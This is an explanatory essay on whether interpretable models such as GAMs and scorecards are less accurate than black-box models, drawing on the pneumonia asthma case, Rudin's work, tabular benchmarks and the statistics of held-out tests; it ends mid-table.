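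Caruana holds that whether the unedited model is correct depends on its use. An insurance company setting prices and reserves needs to know how many patients will die given the care they actually get, so the lower figure for asthmatics is correct for that purpose, though it is wrong for deciding who needs treatment. The held-out score is the same for both uses. London makes a similar point about this case, but Caruana adds a way to notice the problem. Someone who can see the asthma pattern and knows how the hospital intends to use the model can tell that it is unsuitable for that use.

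In a 2024 interview with the North Carolina Medical Journal, Caruana claimed that every model ever trained on medical data has learned half a dozen things that are true in the data but wrong for the intended use. He was speaking from experience and gave no count, so "every" may be too strong, but the cause he describes must be common. If a hospital gives a daily baby aspirin to every patient with certain heart conditions, it will have no records of such patients going without it, so no model can learn from its data what would happen to them without aspirin.

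### What the later model revealed

Two decades after the original project, Caruana and colleagues fitted a GAM to the second data set, which covers 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died. They trained it on 9,847 patients and tested it on the other 4,352. The model had a curve for each input and ten terms for pairs of inputs, such as age and cancer, which a reader can view as heat maps. Its AUC was 0.858, against 0.843 for logistic regression. Caruana says it was as accurate as the best of the old networks on these data.

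The asthma pattern appeared again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, and Caruana's later account adds heart disease. The rule learner had not found rules about chest pain or heart disease. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients too had received earlier and more aggressive care, though they say someone would need to investigate before changing the model. If they are right, the 1990s team had good reason to worry about what else the network had learned, because repairing it for asthma alone would have left several similar errors in place.

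Other curves reflected how people had filled in the records. The curve for heart rate was flat from 40 to 120, and the researchers found that no patient had a recorded rate in that range. Hospital staff had apparently treated all such rates as normal, and the data listed them as 0, the value for 91% of patients. The model also gave a lower risk to patients with no result for blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function, presumably because doctors don't order it for people who look healthy. That pattern would no longer hold if a hospital began to order the test for everyone.

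The age curve was harder to judge. Predicted risk was flat up to about 50, rose steeply from the mid-sixties, jumped at 67 and again at 86, and fell after 100. The jump at 67 might reflect changes in activity or health insurance at retirement. The jump at 86 might reflect doctors treating very old patients differently, or might be an accident of the fitting. Few patients were over 95, so the researchers suspected that the fall after 100 was mild overfitting.

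### Editing the curves

A GAM adds up its terms,

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + …,

so an analyst can redraw one curve without touching the others. Setting f₂ to zero everywhere removes the effect of asthma. Credit scorers were doing something like this long before. Hoadley's comment on Breiman's essay describes "score engineering" at Fair, Isaac, where analysts forced scores to fall as certain kinds of late payment increased, and shrank or enlarged other weights to overcome known weaknesses in the data.

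In *Interpretability, Then What?*, Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022) built a program that lets people edit a GAM's curves, and worked with a physician to edit the pneumonia model. They removed the asthma effect. They also replaced the age curve between 81 and 87 with a straight line. The predicted chance of death had jumped by 4.89% between 86 and 87, so patients just below the jump might have missed care they needed. For patients over 100, they set the risk equal to that of slightly younger patients.

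The program recalculates accuracy after each edit, here on a sample of 5,000 patients. The change for the oldest patients affected 28 people and caused the model to misclassify two more survivors as deaths, so overall accuracy fell by only 2/5,000, or 0.0004. An overall score can also hide poor accuracy in a small group. If the model had been wrong about all 28 patients, those errors would have contributed only 0.0056 to its overall error rate.

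Editing the model doesn't recover asthmatics' true risk. In the invented example, removing the asthma effect would give asthmatics a predicted risk of about 10%, like other patients. The hospital would then admit them, because 10% is above the 8% threshold, but the prediction would still be only half of the true 20%. Wang and colleagues call their asthma edit conservative and say that further experiments are needed to see whether it goes far enough. The doctors knew that asthma should not count as protective, but they couldn't learn from the model or the records how dangerous it was.

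Caruana advises against deleting the asthma column before training, probably because other inputs would take over part of its effect. The data also include wheezing, for instance, and a model trained without the asthma column could learn that wheezing lowers risk. He recommends leaving suspect inputs in, letting the model become as biased as it can, and editing its terms once people can see what it learned.

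### Rudin's argument about high stakes

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, makes the most general case for interpretable models. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that for decisions such as bail, parole and medical treatment, people should build interpretable models from the start instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong in one case in ten, and the user can't tell which.

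An explanation can also match a model's predictions but misdescribe how it works. COMPAS is a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again, and its formula is a trade secret. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a linear model that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin objects that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear, and that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a formula that uses race can approximate one that doesn't. She doesn't claim to know that COMPAS ignores race, but anyone could check whether it does if the formula were published.

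Rudin also points out that COMPAS doesn't account for how serious the current crime is, so judges have to allow for that themselves. She suspects that many don't know this. COMPAS also requires more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) will contain at least one error. Rudin compares it with a list of three rules that uses only age, sex and the number of earlier offences, and that predicts new arrests about as well in data from Broward County, Florida. A defendant could check those facts in a minute. Testing a model on carefully cleaned held-out records would not reveal the typing errors.

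Rudin also points to a conflict of interest. The company that sells a secret score profits from the secrecy, while the harm from a mistake falls on the prisoner it keeps in jail. She therefore suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would only make sellers report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. The stronger rule would never require anyone to accept a less accurate model, and how much it would change depends on how often interpretable models perform as well as black boxes.

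She has worked in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance, and says she has not yet found a high-stakes problem that needs a complete black box. She admits that readable models take more computing and expert time, and that many organisations have no one trained to build them. She argues that for high-stakes decisions this effort costs less than a flawed model. That is plausible for a parole system used to assess thousands of people, but less clearly so for a small clinic with no analyst.

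### The New York manholes

Rudin came to these views through a project that began in 2007 with Con Edison, New York's electricity company. The task was to predict which manholes would catch fire, explode or give off smoke. The data included trouble tickets typed by dispatchers, results from a new inspection programme, and cable records going back to the nineteenth century.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, recalls that whatever her team tried, complex methods did no better than logistic regression. In her earlier paper, she put the difference between algorithms at no more than 1%. But power engineers could discuss a logistic regression, and their comments helped the team find faults in the data and refine the problem. The team corrected the data, discarded some false assumptions about how the records were produced, and refitted the model. Rudin says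 these changes improved accuracy significantly.

This is possible because R*, the lowest error that any rule can reach, depends on the inputs. If an engineer points out that the analysts have misread what a column means, the analysts can build a better input from it, which may lower R*.

The team also made profiles of individual manholes for the engineers to inspect. Radeva, Rudin and colleagues report in *Report cards for manholes* that these helped them remove outliers and falsely predictive features, which are inputs that seem to predict an event but don't. Con Edison had asked for a model that was both accurate and intuitive. The team still tested the model on held-out data. According to AIhub's *AAAI2022 invited talk Cynthia Rudin on interpretable machine learning* (2022), if the company had acted on the top 10% of the ranked list, it could have reduced manhole events in the test period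 by up to 44%. Acting on a random 10% would have prevented about 10% at best.

The project is good evidence that experts can find faults in data when they have something they can read, but weaker evidence of how much the readable model contributed. Rudin gives no accuracy figures from before and after the corrections, and no one showed the same engineers a black box's output for comparison. The engineers might have spotted some of the outliers from the manhole profiles alone, whatever model had produced the ranking.

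### Doctors who have to use the model

London called a blanket preference for simpler but less accurate models a lethal prejudice. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, reply that a blanket preference for accuracy could be lethal too. They accept that his comparison with aspirin is a powerful argument against banning black boxes altogether, but they object that patients benefit only from what doctors do with a prediction, and greater accuracy doesn't guarantee that doctors will do better.

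One reason to want models that people can inspect is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a system's advice even after seeing it perform well. Hatherley and colleagues cite research that finds this most often when the people are experts, when they have seen the system make a mistake, and when the system seems opaque. Suppose a doctor alone is right 80% of the time, and a black box is right 90% of the time. If the doctor follows the black box in a random half of cases, together they are right 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 80 = 85% of the time. A readable model that is right only 88% of the time does slightly better if the doctor follows it in a random three quarters of cases, giving 0.75 × 88 + 0.25 × 80 = 86%.

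These numbers are invented, and the black box would do better with slightly different ones. Experiments would also have to test whether doctors follow a readable model when they shouldn't. Hatherley and colleagues claim only that a less accurate model will sometimes lead to better health, and they expect that black boxes could still bring large benefits to medicine. They also note that accuracy isn't always what a doctor wants most. In a study they cite, some pathologists wanted a system only to point out suspicious areas of an image, which they would then examine themselves.

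Unlike Caruana's, this defence of interpretability would apply even if the model contained no errors, because it concerns whether people use good advice. It would lose its force if doctors came to trust black boxes, whereas the asthma problem would remain.

### Where inspection can fail

People can inspect a model only if they can read it, and even a GAM can be too large to read. Caruana and colleagues also built one to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It had more than 4,000 terms, so instead of going through the whole model, they showed the six largest contributions to risk for each of three patients. This helps a doctor understand a particular prediction, but it is a poor way to find a mistake like the asthma rule, which lowers the predicted risk and so would not be among the terms that raise it most. Sorting the terms by overall importance would help, but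 an error that affects only a rare group could still be far down the list.

A readable curve can also mislead. Caruana and colleagues warn that the curves show correlations, and that adding or removing an input can change the curves for the other inputs. A reader who takes the age curve to show what ageing does to pneumonia patients makes the mistake Breiman saw in people who read regression weights as facts about nature.

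The case for inspection also assumes that the reader knows something that is not in the data. The doctors did in the asthma case, but nobody was sure about patients over 100. Wang and colleagues mention that people who live that long might have genes that help them recover, in which case the fall in risk would be real. They removed it anyway, because wrongly denying care to a very old patient seemed worse than wrongly providing it. That judgement could go the other way elsewhere. Wang and colleagues say they might lower the predicted risk when editing a model for prostate cancer screening, where they regard false alarms as more harmful than missed cases.

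Readers can disagree even about simple curves. Wang and colleagues asked seven data scientists to try the program on a model of loan repayment, which gave slightly worse scores to applicants with almost no debt. Five thought this made sense because such people may have little experience with loans. Two of those five still removed the pattern, and one explained, "We do not want a model to punish people with no debt." A third kept it, and a fourth would have asked a finance expert first. One participant worried about the program itself: "Anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want."

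A held-out test can show whether an edit was a mistake when there are plenty of relevant cases, but when there are none, as with asthmatics outside hospital, it can check neither the reader's judgment nor the model. London's examples of surgeons and vitamins show that medical experts have confidently believed things that trials later refuted. An edit that makes a model more cautious is therefore easier to defend than one that relies on an expert's theory to withhold treatment.

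Finally, someone has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a model that people can inspect. On the data set where the network had an AUC of 0.86 and logistic regression had 0.77, choosing the regression meant misranking nine more of every hundred pairs of patients. Some of those errors could have led a hospital to send a dangerously ill patient home, so the cautious choice also carried risks. The team could measure this loss of accuracy, but not the harm that unknown patterns in the network might have done. On the other data set the gap was about 0.02, and the later GAM closed it, so a hospital could have used a readable model there with almost no loss of accuracy.

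## Whether interpretable models are less accurate

A GAM eventually matched the neural networks on one set of pneumonia records. If readable models could always match black boxes, anyone could have both a good test score and a model to inspect, and much of the dispute would be resolved. Breiman thought this was impossible. He argued that accurate prediction generally needs complex models, so simpler models generally predict less accurately. He called this the "Occam dilemma", after the medieval philosopher who advised people to prefer simple explanations.

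### Single trees against forests

Breiman measured how much accuracy is lost by using an interpretable model. On ten data sets, most of them from a public collection at the University of California, Irvine, he compared a random forest with a single decision tree grown by CART, a method he had helped to invent. He tested the models on the five smaller sets with repeated random splits, as he did with the hepatitis data. The five larger sets came with separate test cases.

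| What the model predicts | Error of single tree | Error of forest | Fall in errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State of a space shuttle system | 0.062% | 0.007% | 89% |
| Which printed letter an image shows | 12.4% | 3.4% | 73% |
| Which handwritten digit an image shows | 17.1% | 6.2% | 64% |
| Whether a radar return is usable | 11.2% | 5.5% | 51% |
| Whether a breast tumour is malignant | 5.9% | 2.9% | 51% |
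| Type of land in a satellite image | 14.8% | 8.6% | 42% |
| Type of junction in a stretch of DNA | 6.2% | 3.9% | 37% |
| Which disease a soybean plant has | 8.6% | 5.7% | 34% |
| Type of glass | 30.4% | 22.0% | 28% |
| Whether a patient develops diabetes | 25.3% | 24.2% | 4% |

The tree misclassified 620 of the 5,000 test letters, and the forest misclassified 170. On the diabetes data, the forest was more accurate by 1.1 percentage points, or about eight of the 768 patients.

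The tumour and diabetes data are both medical, so the field does not explain the difference. The tumour model uses measurements of cells from the tumour itself, which nearly determine the diagnosis. The diabetes model uses eight facts such as age and blood sugar, and two people with the same eight facts may have different outcomes. R*, the lowest error that any rule can reach, is therefore close to zero for tumours and letters, but probably not far below 24% for diabetes. The glass data fit this pattern less well, because both models often misclassify the glass, yet the forest makes more than a quarter fewer errors than the tree.

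How large a gap looks also depends on how one measures it. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites the statistician David Hand's finding that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. Hand measured predictive power by improvement over a trivial guess. Always guessing the most common letter would be wrong about 96% of the time, so on letters the tree achieves (96 − 12.4) / (96 − 3.4), or 90%, of the forest's improvement. Always guessing "no diabetes" would be wrong about 35% of the time, and the same calculation also gives 90%. By this measure the tree does equally well on both problems, although on letters it makes more than three times as many errors as the forest.

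### Rudin's answer

Rudin argues that most tabular data with noisy outcomes do not force a choice between accuracy and interpretability, and that Breiman saw a dilemma partly because his readable models were weak. CART chooses its questions one at a time, taking whichever most improves the prediction at that point, and never revises an earlier choice. This can fail badly for the drug that raises blood pressure in women and lowers it in men. Splitting the patients by sex alone or by dose alone improves the prediction very little, so CART may ask about neither, although the two together would predict the drug's effect. Newer programs search for the best small tree as a whole, and Rudin says they find accurate ones within seconds or minutes, even for large data sets.

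She makes a similar complaint about linear models. A linear model of reoffending must change the risk score by the same amount for every year of age, even though the risk should fall and then level off. A generalized additive model (GAM) can represent that curve and still fit on a sheet of paper.

Her more general argument starts from something Breiman himself had noticed. He named it after *Rashomon*, a Japanese film in which four people give different accounts of the same crime. Many different models often have nearly the same error. With 30 inputs there are about 140,000 ways to choose five of them for a linear regression, and many of those regressions usually come within 1% of the best. Let F be a class of models, R̂(f) the error of model f on the available data, and f̂ the model in F with the lowest error. The Rashomon set is

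S(θ) = {f in F : R̂(f) ≤ R̂(f̂) + θ},

where θ is a small margin, such as one percentage point.

Noise makes this set larger. Suppose a model misses the true pattern in a share e of cases, and chance then flips each yes-or-no label with probability ρ. The model is wrong if it missed the pattern and the label stayed put, or if it caught the pattern and the label flipped. Its error is

e(1 − ρ) + (1 − e)ρ = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)e,

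so the gap between any two models shrinks by the factor 1 − 2ρ. Say a tree misses the pattern in 12% of cases and a forest in 3%. Without noise they are 9 points apart. If chance flips 40% of the labels, their errors become 42.4% and 40.6%, only 1.8 points apart, and a margin of two points now admits the tree to the Rashomon set.

Rudin adds that noisy labels make complex models generalise worse, and an analyst who notices this in the test scores will turn to a simpler class of models. In that class, a larger share of the models perform about as well as the best one.

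Lesia Semenova, Rudin and Ronald Parr proved a theorem about why a large Rashomon set is likely to contain a simple model. It measures the distance between two models by how much their predictions differ. Suppose the Rashomon set of a complex class contains a ball, meaning some model g and every model within distance δ of it, and that every good model in the class has a simple model within distance δ. Then there is a simple model within δ of g, so it lies inside the ball and therefore in the Rashomon set. If the set has room for five such balls that don't overlap, it contains at least five simple models.

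Both suppositions can fail. When labels have little noise, the Rashomon set may be too small to hold such a ball. A simple class may also be unable to approximate the good models, just as no sum of one curve for dose and one for sex comes close to the true effect of the blood-pressure drug. "Simple" here has a mathematical meaning, such as a polynomial of lower degree, so a simple model is not necessarily readable. In practice, nobody can measure the balls in the Rashomon set of a large neural network, so people have to try fitting an accurate, readable model to learn whether one exists.

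A model one percentage point less accurate than the best may fall within the margin for counting as equally good, but it makes 10,000 more errors over a million decisions. Models in the same Rashomon set may also behave differently once conditions change.

### Hoadley's scorecard

Bruce Hoadley's comment on Breiman's essay had already given an example of an accurate, readable model. It describes how Fair, Isaac predicted which credit card holders would fall seriously behind on payments. In a simplified version, the raw inputs were a customer's last twelve monthly bills and payments. Analysts turned these into "characteristics", such as the number of times in six months that the customer had been more than two months late. They divided each characteristic into ranges, assigned points to each range and added up the customer's points. The result is a GAM whose curves are made of steps.

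A typical scorecard had about 15 characteristics. Hoadley had 36 for one data set, and was surprised to find that every model with between 27 and 36 of them did equally well on the test sample. He kept the smallest, which had 27 characteristics and 162 weights, and called it the Fat Scorecard. It slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights that a colleague had earlier trained on the same data. Hoadley then tried to capture interactions by adding small adjustments for overlapping groups of customers, but none improved the score.

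He suspected that some characteristics already captured interactions. Counting how often someone was more than two months late combines many bills and payments into one number, so the analysts had done by hand some of the work that a network does in its inner layers. The comparison was therefore partly between a network and decades of experience with credit data, and a team without that experience might not do as well with a scorecard.

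Hoadley also had three further test samples, taken one, two and three years later. The Fat Scorecard beat a traditional, thinner scorecard on all of them, so its extra size had not made it overfit. He reports no later results for the neural network, so we can't tell whether the readable model stayed accurate longer than the neural network did. He also gives no accuracy figures, so the word "slightly" is the only indication of the size of the win.

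A customer could look up the points for every answer on the Fat Scorecard, and Hoadley says that lawyers and regulators sometimes had to approve the company's models. But although the card predicted well as a whole, only one of its 162 weights was statistically significant, so nobody could safely read each weight as a fact about borrowers.

Hoadley joked about a "Ping-Pong theorem": if the company showed Breiman its best result, Breiman could beat it with a random forest, and if Breiman showed the company his, the company could beat it with a scorecard. Breiman answered that the company's method was an exception, but Rudin thinks it is the norm. Later work supports her, at least in credit scoring. *GAM(L)A* (2022) reports that on one credit data set a GAM performed about as well as a random forest and as XGBoost, a popular method that adds up many small trees. Curves mattered a great deal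 on that data set and interactions hardly at all, but interactions did matter on a set of Boston house prices.

### Comparisons across many data sets

A 2022 comparison examined how common the exceptions are, using 90 tabular data sets with yes-or-no outcomes. Its definition of a readable model was strict, allowing at most seven leaves in a tree, seven rules in a list or seven weights in a regression. The best black box beat the best readable model on 62 of the 90 sets. The gap was small on most sets and very large on a few, and on a few others the readable model won by a wide margin. Black boxes tended to lead by more where a straight boundary separated the two outcomes poorly, and by less where the data were noisier, as expected from Rudin's argument.

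The researchers also trained small readable models to copy the black box's predictions instead of the real labels. Where black boxes had been ahead, these copies did better on average than readable models of the same size trained on the real labels. So part of the gap came from how the readable models had been fitted, and better fitting could remove that part. The comparison also left out GAMs, so it probably overstates the accuracy lost by using a readable model.

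In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared seven kinds of generalized additive models (GAMs) with seven common machine learning models on twenty tabular data sets, in 68,500 runs. They concluded that there is no strict trade-off. Interpretable models are therefore not always less accurate, though they may still be less accurate on particular problems.

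How much accuracy an interpretable model loses depends on the type of model. Billa compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 data sets but included no black boxes. When the outcome was a number, the best results came from symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, and from the explainable boosting machine (EBM), a GAM built from many small trees. Plain linear models were near the bottom. With yes-or-no outcomes, the methods' scores mostly overlapped, though EBMs had a slight lead. An analyst who tries only a linear model may therefore greatly overestimate how much accuracy an interpretable model must lose, especially when predicting numbers.

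A simple model lost little accuracy in the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest run by the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues, where the outcomes were hard to predict. They gave 160 teams data on about 4,200 American families, with almost 13,000 variables covering a child's life from birth to age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age fifteen, including school grades and eviction. On held-out families, the best entries explained about a fifth of the variation in grades and in material hardship, and about a twentieth in the other outcomes. A regression with four inputs did only slightly worse. This fits the argument that complex models gain little when outcomes are noisy. But complex models are also hard to train with three variables for every family, so we can't tell from the contest how much of the result was due to noise and how much to having too little data.

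The broadest test is a benchmark that its maintainers keep up to date. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, went through 1,053 data sets from earlier studies by hand and kept only 51. They rejected many as duplicates, too small or artificial, and others because a random split into training and test cases would not match the real task. They tried up to 200 settings for most methods, so that no method would lose through careless tuning. For each data set they then worked out how far the lowest error reached by any method lay below a given method's error:

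| Method, after tuning | Average distance to the best method |
| --- | --- |
| Linear or logistic regression | 31.4% |
| Random forest | 15.9% |
| EBM | 15.0% |
| LightGBM, a sum of many small trees | 9.0% |
| TabM, a neural network | 7.7% |

For yes-or-no outcomes, "error" here means 1 minus the AUC. If an EBM has an AUC of 0.80, its error is 0.20. An error 15% lower is 0.17, so the best method would have an AUC of 0.83. No single method achieves this everywhere, because the best method differs from one data set to the next. The EBM predicts about as well as the tuned random forest, the kind of model Breiman gave an A+ for prediction, but newer black boxes predict better than both.

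An average over 51 data sets hides a lot of variation. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, tested several readable models on six data sets, two of which show the range. One contains hourly bicycle rentals, and the other health surveys of 70,692 people, half of them with diabetes.

| Readable model | Typical error in rentals per hour | AUC for diabetes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear or logistic regression | 141.9 | 0.825 |
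| EBM with one curve per input | 99.8 | 0.829 |
| EBM with added terms for pairs of inputs | 49.4 | 0.831 |
| BAM, fifteen simple terms for pairs | 66.0 | 0.824 |

The choice of model makes almost no difference on the diabetes data but matters a lot on the bicycle data, where adding terms for pairs of variables halves the error. This is because people ride to work on weekday mornings and go out later at weekends. A single curve for the hour of the day has to average these two patterns, while a term that combines hour and type of day can show each of them.

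But Koike says that the pair terms in an EBM are often so jagged that nobody can check them against what they know. Koike's method, BAM, allows only smooth single bumps or hollows. On the bicycle data, this raises the error from 49.4 to 66.0. So even among models that people call interpretable, making a model more readable can reduce its accuracy, and the size of the loss depends on how closely someone intends to read it.

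### Foundation models for tables

Rudin wrote in 2025 that complex neural networks "haven't made a dent on a multitude of noisy problems." The strongest challenge to this comes from tabular foundation models, which are neural networks trained in advance on a huge number of tables, many of them artificial. A user gives the network a new table of labelled cases, and it predicts the unlabelled ones without further training. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes one with 220 million weights. By September 2026, every method in the top ten on the TabArena benchmark was either a foundation model or an automated system that tunes and combines many models. The most accurate version of TabPFN-3.5 beat the best model of any other kind on 96% of TabArena's test splits. Two months later, *Seldon TFM family* (2026) listed two newer foundation models, LimiX-2 and Kumo-Tabular, ahead of its own on the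 same benchmark.

A model can be more accurate in nearly every comparison, but only by a small amount each time. *TabAbax* (2026) printed a TabArena ranking in November 2026 in which the best method's error was on average about 17% below that of a tuned EBM. A bank with millions of customers would pay for that difference, but it is much smaller than the gap between trees and forests on most of Breiman's data sets. TabArena mixes noisy problems, such as loan default, with nearly noise-free ones, such as the strength of concrete, so the average can't show how much of the 17% gap comes from the noisy problems that Rudin was writing about.

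*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) makes foundation models partly readable by replacing the last layer with a weighted average of the labels of past cases. A lender could then see which earlier borrowers a prediction rests on and how much each one counts. On 55 data sets, this change did not noticeably reduce accuracy. But the rest of the network still determines which borrowers are similar, and nobody can read that part. A loan officer could question a strange comparison but couldn't look up a general rule, as they could on a scorecard.

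### What a constraint can and cannot do

People sometimes say that interpretability improves accuracy. Taken literally, as a claim about the best model that could exist, this is false. If G is the readable part of a larger class F, every model in G is also in F, so

min R(f) over G ≥ min R(f) over F.

Having more models to choose from can't make the best one worse. The same holds for error on the training data.

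However, people have to estimate the best model in a class from limited data, and a constraint can improve the estimate. Suppose an analyst predicts blood pressure by linear regression from n patients, and the noise has variance σ². Estimating k weights adds roughly kσ²/n to the expected squared error on new patients. With 155 patients, 19 weights add about 12% of σ² and one weight adds less than 1%. Dropping 18 inputs will therefore improve the predictions unless those inputs together would have reduced the error by more than about 12% of σ². With 15,500 patients the threshold falls to about 0.1%, and keeping all the inputs is usually better. The same effect probably made Breiman's full regression less accurate on the hepatitis patients.

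Readability only partly explains this, because any constraint that makes the estimate more stable can help. A random forest gains stability by averaging many trees, which produces a model nobody can read. Foundation models gain it from their earlier training, and Erickson and colleagues found that these models did especially well on the smaller data sets in TabArena. Accuracy is therefore a weaker reason than it used to be for choosing a simple model when data are scarce.

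A readable model can also improve accuracy by leading people to repair the data, as Rudin believes happened with the New York manholes. A black box trained on the repaired data would benefit too. A team could build a readable model first, use it to find faults in the records, and then compare it with a black box. If the black box is still more accurate, the team knows how much accuracy it would give up by choosing the readable model.

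### Where readability still costs accuracy

Interpretable models lose the most accuracy when many inputs act together and the labels contain little noise. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that GAMs lose accuracy when these interactions dominate, though they remain competitive with neural networks on small tabular datasets. Images and language are extreme cases. If a photograph shows a chair, the correct label is always "chair", but a single pixel carries almost no information without the pixels around it. Both assumptions of the simpler-models theorem are then doubtful, because few models are nearly as accurate as the best one and no sum of simple curves closely approximates those few. Rudin accepts that very complex neural networks dominate in both fields.

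This seems to conflict with an earlier claim by Rudin and colleagues that interpretable models can solve even the hardest benchmarks in computer vision. The two claims are compatible given what "interpretable" means there. Some of these models are neural networks that must classify a picture, such as one of a bird, by comparing parts of it with parts of training pictures. A person can see that the network matched one wing with another, but not how it calculated their similarity. These models are accurate because most of the network is as complex as it would be without this requirement.

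In 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the inner workings of language models simpler. In an ordinary transformer, the type of network behind most language models, each unit connects to many others. Gao's team trained small transformers on Python code while forcing nearly all the connection weights to be zero, leaving about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. They then looked for the smallest circuit, or set of connected units, that could still do a given task.

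In one task, the model had to close a quotation with the right kind of quotation mark. One unit in the circuit for this task detects that a quotation has opened, and another registers whether the mark was single or double. A later step finds the opening mark again and copies its type to the end. People can follow the whole circuit and test it by removing parts. Across the tasks, the circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary transformers that predicted text equally well.

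The main drawback was the extra computation. Gao and colleagues estimated that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much as an ordinary model of the same ability, so a developer who insists on sparse weights with a fixed budget gets a much less capable model. When the researchers made the networks larger but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, the models became more capable and easier to read. Adding more nonzero weights made them more capable but harder to read. The researchers had not found a way to keep circuits this simple beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and the largest language models have many thousands of times as many.

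## What a test can show when data are scarce

Comparisons of readable models with black boxes rely on held-out scores, which often differ by only a percentage point or two. Each score estimates the model's error on unlimited new cases, and the estimate can be far off when there are few test cases. This is true even of an ideal test, whose cases are drawn independently from the population on which people will use the model.

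### How far a score can be from the truth

Write R̂(f) for the share of n test cases that a model f gets wrong, and R(f) for its generalisation error. In 1963 the statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved an inequality which implies that, for any margin ε,

P(|R̂(f) − R(f)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

The left side is the chance that the score misses the true error by ε or more. Setting the right side to 0.05 and solving for ε gives a margin that holds with 95% confidence:

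ε = √(ln(2/0.05) / (2n)).

| Test cases | Margin, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| 16 (a tenth of Breiman's hepatitis patients) | 34 |
| 155 (all of them) | 11 |
| 5,000 (his chlorine test) | 1.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.14 |

The formula doesn't depend on the model's form. It applies equally to a scorecard and to a network with a billion weights, so people who can't read a model can still work out how far to trust its test score. But halving the margin of error takes four times as many cases.

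Hoeffding's margin holds for every possible error rate, so it is too wide for models that are seldom wrong. A common approximation, 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), uses the measured error p. If Breiman's forest had made its 12.3% error on 155 fresh patients, this margin would be about 5 percentage points, so the true error could plausibly be from 7% to 17.5%. The logistic regression's 17.4% error is just inside that range.

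### Eight patients

The two hepatitis models differ by 5.1 points, or about eight patients. Since both models were tested on the same patients, we can compare them more precisely by looking only at the patients they disagreed on. If they disagreed on eight and the forest was right on all of them, luck is a poor explanation, because eight coin flips all land the same way less than 1% of the time. If they disagreed on twenty, and the forest was right on fourteen and the regression on six, the gap is still eight patients, but twenty coin flips split at least that unevenly about 12% of the time. Breiman reported only the error rates, so readers can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

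His hundred repetitions of the split don't settle it either, because they all use the same 155 patients. They produce about 1,550 test predictions, and counting those as separate cases would wrongly shrink the Hoeffding margin from 11 points to 3.4.

Statisticians had warned about this. Efron, in his comment on Breiman's essay, called cross-validation "an uncertain methodology". Cox suspected that it could give a "quite misleading illusion of stability" when a model with many inputs happens to separate the outcomes perfectly. The statistician Andrew Gelman notes that cross-validation is noisy for yes-or-no outcomes, so a much better model can score almost the same as a worse one, even on a large data set.

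Counting errors discards information about a model's predicted probabilities. In Gelman's example, a model raises its estimate of a patient's chance of having a rare disease from one in a million to one in a thousand. This could matter a great deal to a doctor, but the best yes-or-no guess is still "no", so the error count stays the same. A log score gives a penalty of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model assigned to the actual outcome. If the patient turned out to have the disease, the penalty would fall from 13.8 to 6.9. The test can only show this benefit if it includes a patient with the disease. Otherwise, the estimate of one in a million gets a slightly smaller penalty.

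### No failures in n cases

People who worry about rare disasters often have a test with no failures in it at all. Suppose a model fails with probability p on each case. The chance that it gets through n independent cases without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce a clean record at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms and using ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p gives p ≈ ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 cases without a failure, one can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

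Here n is the number of cases of the kind in question. Wang and colleagues checked their edits to the pneumonia model on 5,000 patients, but only 28 of those patients were over 100 years old. Even if a model had made no mistakes on those 28, its error rate for patients that old could be as high as 10%.

In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to driverless cars. In 2013, there were 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95% confidence that the death rate for driverless cars is no higher, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years. If the company changed the software in that time, it would, strictly speaking, have to start counting again.

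Real cars will sometimes kill people, so Kalra and Paddock also asked how many miles it would take to measure the death rate to within 20%. That requires (1.96/0.2)², or about 96 deaths. At the human rate, 96 deaths take 8.8 billion miles, which the same fleet would need 400 years to drive. A safer car would need even more miles, because its fatal crashes would be further apart. Injuries are more frequent, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough to show with 95% confidence that a car injures people no more often than human drivers do.

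Driverless cars have since covered much of this distance. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service in several American cities, had driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver by March 2026. That is still short of 275 million, but it is plenty for more common harms. Waymo had about three crashes with serious or fatal injuries, where human drivers on similar roads would have had about fifty. In three cities it had none, and the rule of three shows how differently one should read those three clean records:

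| City | Miles without a driver | Human rate of serious crashes, per million miles | Highest rate consistent with Waymo's record | Chance that human drivers would have had none |
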